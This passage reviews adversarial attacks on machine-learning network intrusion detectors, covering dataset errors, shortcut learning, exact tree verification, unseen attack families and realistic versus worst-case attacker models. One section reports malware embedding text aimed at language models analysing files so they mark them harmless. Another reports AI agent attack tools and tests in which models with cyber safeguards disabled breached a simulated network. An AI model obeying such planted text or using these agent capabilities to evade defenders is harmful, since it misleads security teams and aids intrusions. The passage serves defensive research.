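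The forest's accuracy at 0.01 was 26.8% and its F1 was 0.116. According to the paper, the forest failed to recognise normal traffic, but this is hard to reconcile with an F1 so far below the accuracy and an average precision of 0.728.

The neural network's advantage at 0.01 also holds under this check. Its 95.5% accuracy under FGSM means about 11,100 errors. Even if every error were an attack that passed as normal, the network would still have caught 94% of attacks. PGD, the stronger attack, lowered accuracy to 85.4%, which guarantees only that the network caught at least about 80% of attacks. At a limit of 0.1, PGD left all three models between 28% and 30% accuracy, and we can't tell from these figures alone how many attacks any of them missed.

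### Errors and corrections in CIC-IDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CIC-IDS2017 by simulating users and attacks on a test network, then used software to group the recorded packets into labelled flows. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that this software ended a TCP flow at the first FIN flag. Each computer sends a FIN when it has finished sending data, and the connection closes only after both have done so. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label, and such fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

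The institute had also labelled every flow between an attacking machine and its victim during a set period as an attack, even if the connection failed and carried no data. Engelen and colleagues moved these empty flows to a new category, "attempted", which reduced web password-guessing flows from 1,365 to 151 and botnet flows from 2,208 to 738. They could not repair DoS Hulk, a flooding tool that was supposed to keep connections open but sent the server requests to close them. Hulk accounts for about 92% of the denial-of-service (DoS) flows in their corrected data, so it probably dominates that category in Zaro's data too.

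A random forest had an overall accuracy of 99% on both the original and corrected versions, which helps explain why the errors went unnoticed. But its F1 for botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99 after the corrections. On the original data, the forest had learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet activity. Engelen and colleagues call this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to separate the classes in one dataset but has little to do with the attack.

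Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, also reported duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and unlabelled attacks. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, documented more errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and published a recreated dataset.

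Zaro started from the release by Liu and colleagues and treated "attempted" attacks as harmless. Zaro then removed 28 flows with contradictory labels and 384,746 exact duplicates, which could have put copies of the same flow in both the training and test sets. About 1.7 million flows remained.

Raj and colleagues report no similar check of ACI-IoT-2023, and their counts are inconsistent. One table lists 6,380 password-guessing flows in the entire dataset, but the test set, a fifth of the data, contains 7,418.

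### Possible reasons for the reversal

Shortcut learning could explain much of the random forest's collapse. Engelen and colleagues advise researchers to remove flow IDs, addresses, source ports and timestamps before training, because a model can learn from them when a simulated attack took place or which machine launched it. They consider the destination port debatable. Zaro removed all of these, but Raj and colleagues kept the flow ID, both ports and the timestamp.

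If the forest learned that port scans took place during a certain half-hour, it could recognise them almost perfectly without learning what a scan looks like. If timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 would shift each flow by about 14 minutes and move many scans out of the half-hour. If port numbers were spread evenly over their full range, the same change would move a flow by 189 ports, for example from port 80 to 269, where the attack probably wouldn't reach a web server. Nobody has tested how much the forest relied on these features.

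The two studies also measure the size of a change differently. With standard deviation $\sigma$, Raj and colleagues can change a raw value $x$ by up to $\varepsilon\sigma$. Zaro first takes logarithms, so with $\sigma_{\log}$ as the standard deviation of the logarithms, a change of $\varepsilon$ multiplies $1+|x|$ by

$$e^{\varepsilon \sigma_{\log}}$$

For the typical feature in Zaro's data, this factor is 1.9 at a limit of 0.2. Suppose that flow durations in the other dataset have a standard deviation of 20 seconds. A limit of 0.01 then allows a change of 0.2 seconds, enough to lengthen a one-millisecond probe to 201 milliseconds. Zaro's limit of 0.2 would typically allow only about 1.9 milliseconds. A 20-second flow could grow to 20.2 seconds under the limit of 0.01 and typically to about 38 seconds under Zaro's. The limit of 0.01 can therefore allow the larger change when flows are very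 short. Port scans often consist of such flows, and they make up over a third of ACI-IoT-2023.

The rule for raising an alert may also matter. Raj and colleagues' forest chooses whichever of 12 classes gets the most votes. If 40 of 100 trees vote for normal traffic, 30 for a port scan and 30 for another kind of scan, the forest labels the flow as normal, although 60 trees voted for an attack. Zaro's forest has two classes and raises an alert whenever the attack score exceeds a threshold that 1% of harmless flows exceed. If harmless flows rarely get many attack votes, that threshold can be far below half, and an altered attack must change many more trees' votes to avoid an alert.

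Even the networks that both studies call convolutional differ. Zaro's has two convolutional layers, but Raj and colleagues' consists of six fully connected layers, so its higher score is not evidence about convolution.

How hard the researchers searched for evasions does not explain the opposite results for random forests. A more direct attack on Raj and colleagues' forest could only have lowered its score further, and Zaro's forest kept its high score under a search that finds every evasion within its limits.

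### An exact search on the trees

Because a forest's output changes only at its trees' thresholds, a solver can represent each split as a yes-or-no choice and work through the combinations. Let $s$ be the attack score, $t$ the alert threshold and $C$ the set of 42 features open to change. For each attack $x$, Zaro's solver looks for an altered version $x'$ with

$$s(x') < t, \qquad |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for } j \in C, \qquad x'_j = x_j \;\text{ for } j \notin C$$

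It also keeps counts as whole numbers and each average between its minimum and maximum. If the solver proves that no such version exists, the attack counts as certified.

Zaro applied this search to up to 200 flows per attack family in each of five runs. At a limit of 0.2, the forest's worst-case robustness was between 99.8% and 99.9%, and XGBoost's was about 100%. At 0.5, the forest's was between 98.8% and 99.3%. These figures are ranges because the solver ran out of time on some flows.

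At 0.2, the convolutional network caught 90.9% of attacks under the strongest evasion method tested, which queried the network's score while changing one feature at a time. It caught 97.0% under white-box PGD. Part of that difference may come from the samples, since the query test gave more weight to small attack families, on which the neural networks did worst. At 0.5, under the same query method, the convolutional network caught 18.7% and the forest caught 99.8%.

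The exact result depends on which features Zaro held fixed. These include the server's replies, the TCP flags and the initial window size, a value that each computer sends when a connection opens. Zaro suggests, without having checked, that the trees may be hard to evade because many of their splits use such features. But an attacker who controls the sending machine can set the flags and window size of its own packets, and Li's study of smoothing counted TCP flags among the features an attacker controls directly. A botnet operator may also control the server's replies by running the server. The solver could not change any of these features, so the forest might be considerably weaker against an attacker who can.

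Earlier results, though from other datasets, tend to support Raj and colleagues. Alatawi's random forest missed far more transferred attacks than the multilayer perceptron did, and Rajhans and Khawarev's random forest on UNSW-NB15 did badly under Square Attack.

Raj and colleagues attribute the forest's fragility to its thresholds, arguing that a tiny change can push a feature across one and flip the decision. Zaro's forest and XGBoost also split at thresholds, so thresholds alone do not make a detector fragile. As further support, Raj and colleagues report a score called CLEVER, which normally estimates the smallest change that would make a model err. But their formula averages the distances between samples of the same class and does not involve the model, so it cannot show that one model is more robust than another.

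The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference reversed the ranking, and no published experiment appears to have tested these differences separately. The easiest test would be to retrain Raj and colleagues' forest without flow IDs, ports and timestamps and repeat the same attack. If the forest's performance still fell sharply, the next step would be to hold the server's replies and TCP flags fixed, then to change the scaling and the alert rule one at a time.

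Raj and colleagues also used one dataset and one random seed, and they acknowledge that their altered samples do not correspond to working packets. Zaro's altered flows have a similar problem. After the main attacks, between 74% and 93% broke at least one of the relations that should hold between features, averaged over the relations tested. Zaro repeated most of the attacks with those relations enforced, and the forest's score stayed at 99.8%. Inconsistent features are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although real packets still might not be able to produce the altered values.

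### Attack families missing from training

Zaro's main experiment tested whether a detector that withstands altered versions of known attacks also catches new ones. CIC-IDS2017 contains six attack families with enough flows to test. Zaro removed each family in turn from the training data, retrained the detectors on the other five and on normal traffic, and measured how many flows of the missing family they caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The fourth detector was a transformer, a neural network that learns how strongly each feature should influence how it processes the others.

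| Family missing from training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS, from one machine | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS, from many machines | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
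| Average over missing families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Altered attacks from known families, limit 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |

Every detector caught far more of the altered attacks than of the new ones. The difference was 24 points for the forest and 72 for the transformer. It was still between 15 and 57 points when Zaro weighted families by their number of test flows, which gives more weight to the two flooding families.

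The random forest and XGBoost were equally robust to altered attacks, but the random forest detected almost twice as many new attacks. Both tree models differed from the neural networks in robustness, although comparing robustness alone would not have shown which tree model was better.

Detection rates also varied widely between training runs, which an average can hide. The transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The forest caught over 80% of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. The runs differed only in the random samples of flows and the starting state of the models. The botnet and web results come from just 221 and 32 test flows per run, so Zaro draws no conclusions about those two families.

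Anomaly detectors need no examples of attacks, but at the same 1% false-positive rate, an isolation forest caught only 10.5% of attacks on average and an autoencoder 4.6%. An attack triggered an alert only if it looked more unusual than 99% of harmless flows, and most did not. A reader would have expected much higher detection rates from their AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90. XGBoost likewise had an AUC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only about 10% of them.

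### Disguising a known attack or bringing a new one

An attacker who disguises a port scan changes some features of traffic that the detector has learned to recognise. The altered scan usually keeps others, such as many connections that get little or no reply, and the detector can use these to catch it. Data theft over one long, ordinary-looking connection may have none of these features. The robustness score covers the feasible sets $F(x_i)$ around known attacks, and this new attack lies outside all of them.

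Sommer and Paxson gave a general reason to expect this difficulty in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning works best at recognising activity similar to its examples and is much less suited to finding activity unlike anything it has seen. Consistent with this, all four of Zaro's classifiers caught DDoS attacks without having trained on any, plausibly because the DoS attacks still in the training data resemble them. But attacks that look similar to people may not look similar to a model. When DoS attacks were left out of the training data instead, the tree models caught nearly all of them, while the neural networks missed about 96%.

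Researchers sometimes alter known attacks to create stand-ins for zero-day attacks, those that defenders have not seen before. Zaro originally planned to do this and included the missing families only to check that the stand-ins behaved like new attacks, which they did not. Zaro also blended pairs of flows from different attack families, and the detectors caught between 70.6% and 94.8% of the blends, again many more than they caught from the missing families. The blends lay between attacks the detectors had been trained on, so they were a poor substitute for new attacks.

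A missing family only approximates a zero-day attack, because it comes from the same test network as the training data. A new attack on another network could be harder to detect, or easier if it resembled a known one. Zaro cites a study by Sarhan and colleagues in which detectors caught most unseen attack classes and failed only on certain groups.

The size of the gap also depends on the data. On a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the forest caught 83.3% of new attacks on average, XGBoost 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%, while all three caught more than 96% of altered attacks. Zaro ran that test with only three random seeds and without the transformer. In another test, on CIC-IDS2017, Zaro trained the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and tested them on the latest 30%. The forest's average for new attacks fell to 69.6%, and the gap remained for all three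 models tested.

Zaro did not test any defences. Adversarial training adds variants of attacks the detector already knows, so it could raise the robustness score without improving detection of new attack families. Nobody has yet tested this under this protocol.

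## Whether to assume a realistic or a worst-case attacker

Researchers usually justify their choice of attacker either as the strongest they can construct or as one who resembles the intruders an organisation will probably face.

### The argument for the worst case

The argument for the strongest attacker has four steps:

1. A defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance of how it works.
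2. That ignorance does not last, because designs leak.
3. A detector that resists the strongest attacker also resists every weaker one.
4. One test against the strongest attacker therefore covers them all.

The warning against relying on an attacker's ignorance comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs's principle. A cipher should stay secure even if an enemy knows its whole design, as long as the key remains secret, and users can replace a leaked key within minutes. A learned detector has no obvious key. Its trained parameters come closest, since retraining replaces them, but models trained on similar data tend to share mistakes. Fogla and colleagues in effect proposed a key when they suggested that PAYL choose a distance between bytes at random.

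A detector's design could plausibly leak, since many organisations run the same commercial products and staff change employers. But an attacker who learns which algorithm and features a detector uses may still not know its parameters or alert threshold. The risk of leaks therefore supports assuming that the attacker knows the design, while full white-box access is a stronger assumption.

The most important claim is that a detector that withstands a stronger attacker also withstands weaker ones, because it lets one test replace many. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* relies on this claim, which holds only if the weaker attacker's feasible sets lie inside the stronger attacker's and the search misses no evasion.

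*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests detectors that adjust as malware changes over time against two attackers with different feasible sets. The white-box attacker has full access to the model and uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to edit the input features. The black-box attacker knows only what type of features the detector uses, can query it for a score, and alters real Windows programs in ways that keep them working. The first attacker can produce feature values that no program has, while the second may change a program far more than a PGD limit allows. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured a gap of this kind between PGD and real alterations to Windows programs. A detector that withstands the white-box attacker could therefore still fail against the black-box one.

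The search for a worst-case attack can also miss attacks that would succeed, for example because of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers, all accepted at the same machine learning conference, and circumvented seven of them with three attack techniques designed to overcome gradient masking.

Even when both conditions hold, only a good result carries over to weaker attackers. A detector that fails against an attacker with full knowledge may still stop nearly everyone else. A worst-case test can therefore show that a detector is suitable for general use, but it cannot show that a detector which fails is a poor choice for a particular network.

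### The argument for realism

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. White-box access to a NIDS requires control of a well-protected machine.
2. An attacker with that control has easier options than calculating an evasion, such as switching the detector off.
3. Attackers take the cheapest route to their goal.
4. White-box tests therefore direct effort towards defences against attacks that hardly ever happen.

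*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* concludes that most defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit for the resources they require. It considers the most practical attacks on a NIDS to be blind changes, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

Some researchers who developed worst-case testing also want more realistic targets. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini urges researchers to attack real systems under realistic assumptions. For malware detectors, he assumes that the attacker has almost no query access and doesn't know the model or how it extracts features. He adds that the usual limits on the size of a change don't matter there. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how the standard robustness test applies to deployed systems, where attackers can do more than alter inputs.

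The claim that white-box access requires a break-in fits a detector that an organisation trains on its own traffic. It fits a commercial product less well, because an attacker can buy a copy and use what they learn from it against every customer with a similar configuration. Within an organisation, access to the model also does not always bring control over the detector. An employee who can read a backup copy may have no authority to switch the detector off, and switching it off might itself raise an alarm.

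Transfer weakens the argument further, because an attacker can calculate gradients on a surrogate, as in Alatawi's tests. An attacker may not even need gradients. In response to the objection that real attackers do not compute them, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. Gradients shorten the search, but the evasions exist however they are found.

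Researchers also disagree about what "realistic" means. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) describes its assumptions as realistic and assumes the attacker has no access to the model or training data. Yet its attacker can probe the detector repeatedly, observe indirect feedback and avoid detection. Apruzzese and colleagues rank such feedback among the hardest things for an attacker to obtain in NIDS.

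### What studies of deployed systems found

At a research seminar in July 2022, participants from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) checked this claim, first by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

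The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. Most resembled nothing in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found disguises that have been familiar for decades, but no sign that anyone had used gradients.

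This is good evidence that simple methods still work, but weaker evidence that attackers don't use sophisticated ones. The samples came from cases near the decision boundary, so they left out pages that the system confidently accepted as harmless, and a strong evasion might produce such a page. A finished page also may not show how the attacker chose the changes. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

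Their second case is Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. Each layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers aim to stop attacks at scale, including repeated querying. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision depends on several layers and is not immediate, so an attacker may not know which action caused it. An experiment that gives the attacker direct access to the last layer's model omits most of the defenses a spammer has to get past.

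The third case concerns how to measure an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest, teams had to disguise phishing pages from a detector they could query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winner's attack took less effort if effort is measured in queries. Measuring time instead might reverse the order, although the winning team could have submitted late because it started late.

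Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning. Just three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. They also found that papers used even basic labels inconsistently. One paper used "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model but has no access to the training data, while another called almost the same attacker "grey-box".

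In a wider survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) questioned 271 people who work with AI in industry, 201 of whom answered every question. They asked who could access each system's data and model, then compared the answers with what six kinds of published attack require. All six, including evasion and poisoning, were relevant in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers could alter more of the training data or make more queries than they realistically could. Companies generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or gave no access at all.

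The participants worked on many kinds of AI, so the survey does not measure access to intrusion detectors. A company may offer an image recogniser to customers, who can then query it, but it has no reason to offer them its NIDS. However, Grosse and colleagues asked about permitted access, and note that the real opportunities for attack may be greater. They add that some attacks need little data or few queries, so restricting these does not make a system safe.

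### When a robust model is worth its cost

The realist argument treats effort spent on robustness as a cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when that cost is worthwhile. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are adversarial attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The calculation assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model misjudges attacks no more often than other inputs. The two models cost the same when

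$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z = \frac{c_a\, p\, A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\, p}$$

If both kinds of error are weighted equally, this reduces to $z = Ap$. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues also estimate that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, far above the factor of 8 to 10 that Dyrmishi and colleagues give. Raff and colleagues recommend against robust models for most companies and favour changes to the surrounding system.

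Intrusion detection differs from their example because attacks are much rarer and missing one can do much more harm than a false alert. The next table applies the formula to a network with a million flows a day, 20 of them malicious, and an ordinary detector with 99% accuracy. All 20 are assumed to be adversarial.

| Cost of a successful attack, compared with an ordinary error | Extra errors a day worth accepting |
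|---|---|
| The same | About 20 |
| 100 times as much | About 1,980 |
| 1,000 times as much | About 19,400 |

Almost all ordinary errors on this network are false alerts. If each takes a minute to review, a cost ratio of 1,000 equates a successful attack with about 17 hours of review, which is low for a serious intrusion. But reviewing 19,400 more alerts a day would take about 40 more analysts. Without them, real alerts would go unread and the robust detector would lose its benefit. The formula doesn't account for how many alerts a team can review.

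The recommendation against robustness therefore depends heavily on treating a successful attack and an ordinary error as equally harmful. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that robust models can become worthwhile when a successful attack does far more harm. For a NIDS, the false-positive rate probably matters more than the formula. A robust model could be worth building if it keeps this rate low, but not if it floods analysts with false alarms, however well it resists evasion.

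### Attackers who try to mislead AI analysis

In recorded attacks, intruders mostly use ordinary routes. More than 97% of attacks on user identities rely on guessing passwords, according to Microsoft figures reported in Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* (2025). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with flaws in public applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. These figures support the claim that attackers take low-effort routes, but they cover only detected attacks and don't show whether intruders disguised their activity after getting in.

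There is now direct evidence that some attackers try to defeat AI-based defences. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from the security research group Cisco Talos, describes malware containing text written for the language models that security teams increasingly use to help analyse suspicious files. The text's only purpose is to make the model classify the file as harmless or not worth examining.

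Talos collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. Fetterman does not compare them with the total number of malicious files, so the count shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. The best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure comes from a laboratory, so the success rate against working security teams could be higher or lower.

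The technique spread by copying. Over 15 months, Talos found the earliest family's text, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four groups or individuals. In 2002, Wagner and Soto had predicted a similar pattern for attack scripts.

These cases give some support to both sides. Attackers do respond to learned defences, so a test with only unaware attackers is incomplete. But they responded with a simple guess that required no gradients or access to the model. The target was also a language model, which may mistake the contents of a file for its instructions. A NIDS that classifies packet counts and durations does not have this weakness. Fetterman adds that the text is always detectable because it has to be readable, though a defender must still look for it and recognise its purpose in new wording.

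### AI-run attack tools

If attackers avoid elaborate evasion because it takes too much skilled work, reducing that work could change their behaviour. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described early experiments with AI agents, not yet at a large scale. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that by November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to many intrusions involving such tools.

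One of these tools is ARTEX, a program for authorised security testing that appeared on a public code site in July 2026. The operator sets a goal, and language-model agents plan and carry out the steps, using the results to choose the next ones. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), Microsoft found no new attack techniques in it. Operators change details such as network addresses to get past simple signatures, but by default ARTEX does not disguise its behaviour, and its rapid bursts of varied requests stand out in logs. The NCSC concluded that tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed" and warned that later tools may not make that trade.

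The speed of AI-assisted attacks is well documented. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker was reading subscriber records within seven minutes of the first recorded command. Microsoft believes the attacker used a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI. When the network blocked outgoing connections, the attacker found another route within minutes. Microsoft took this speed as a strong sign of AI assistance, but Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* notes that the evidence does not establish full autonomy.

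A fast attack can still fail. In October 2026, a group using ARTEX made more than 151,000 failed attempts to log in to 327 accounts at eight organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that Microsoft saw no successful logins from this campaign. However, the same group gained privileged access elsewhere using stolen application credentials.

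None of these cases, as reported, involves altering traffic to mislead a learned detector. The tool at the internet provider adapted to a failed connection, which it could observe, but it could not detect an alert on an analyst's console and so could not adapt to one. In 2025, two Microsoft executives listed "real-time evasion of security controls" among attackers' uses of AI, but that phrase covers many controls besides learned detectors.

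A rough cost calculation shows where automation could help an attacker. Suppose the attacker makes $q$ trials against a live detector. Let $E$ be the cost of building the tools, $w$ the work per trial, $r$ the chance that one trial leads to discovery, and $L$ the loss if it does. If the trials are independent, the expected cost is

$$C(q) = E + qw + \big(1-(1-r)^q\big)L$$

Automation lowers $E$ and $w$, but it does not lower $r$ and may raise it by producing more conspicuous traffic. With $r$ at 1%, an attacker who makes 50 trials has about a 40% chance of discovery, and one who makes 320 has a 96% chance. For trials on a purchased copy or a surrogate in a private laboratory, $r$ is zero, so automation adds no risk. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reproduce a practitioner's comment that the main expense is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious marks, not calculating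 the evasion, which makes $E$ especially important. AI systems that write software could reduce that expense, though none of the cases above shows attackers using them for this.

Automating attacks with agents may also change which organisations attackers study closely. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only uniform automated scans. He argues that agents can now examine an ordinary organisation's unusual systems in detail, so being obscure no longer protects it. If he is right, a rare or home-made detector is less safe than it was when nobody bothered to study it. This is a forecast from someone who advises defenders, but it is plausible because agents reduce the effort needed to study each target.

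Tests of AI models' hacking ability do not yet settle whether evaluations should assume a realistic or a worst-case attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

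These results show that models have become much better at finding a way into a network. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that they provide no evidence that a model could evade "a capable security operations team". A test of evasion would put a learned detector and active defenders on the network, tell the model to remain unnoticed, and record how many of its actions raised alerts. Running the test with and without giving the model a copy of the detector would show how much the copy helps.

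### Reporting several attackers and their costs

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues propose describing attackers by the resources their attacks require, including human effort, and see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge. Grosse and colleagues also want the attacker model to include the resources required. A researcher can follow both suggestions by testing the same detector against several attackers and stating the resources each would need.

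| Attacker in the test | Costs to report | What the test is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a known tool unchanged | Price and availability of the tool | Estimating detection of mass attacks |
| Alters traffic without any feedback | Delay, extra packets, weaker attack | Measuring how much a cheap disguise achieves |
| Sees a limited number of verdicts | Queries, hours of work, alerts raised on the way | Deciding how much feedback to restrict |
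| Buys the product or trains a surrogate | Price, data, laboratory time | Judging detectors that many organisations use |
| Knows the detector and its defence fully | Access needed, computing time | Finding hidden weaknesses and refuting claims of robustness |

For the last test, the researcher should also report which search methods they used and for how long.

Separate scores also let an organisation apply its own estimate of who will attack it. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of attacks that come from attacker $k$, and $m_k$ the number that a detector misses out of 100 such attacks. The expected number missed per 100 attacks is

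$$\sum_k \pi_k m_k$$

Of the two invented detectors compared earlier, Detector A misses 1 in 100 attacks when they are unaltered, 40 when the attacker alters timing, and 45 when the attacker can edit any feature. Detector B misses 8, 8 and 90 under the same three conditions.

| Unaltered | Timing altered | Any feature edited | A misses | B misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 2% | 8.9 | 9.6 |
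| 70% | 28% | 2% | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 13.2 | 16.2 |

A modest rise in the share of attacks with altered timing makes B the better choice, and a modest rise in the share of the strongest attacks makes A better again. Few organisations could state these shares with confidence, but they can check whether their choice stays the same across a range of plausible values. They could not do this with a single score against one type of attacker.

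Figures for the queries, hours, packets and money an attack requires also stay useful longer than the label "realistic". If a new tool cuts a week of skilled work to an afternoon, a reader can update the figures for each attack without repeating the experiment.
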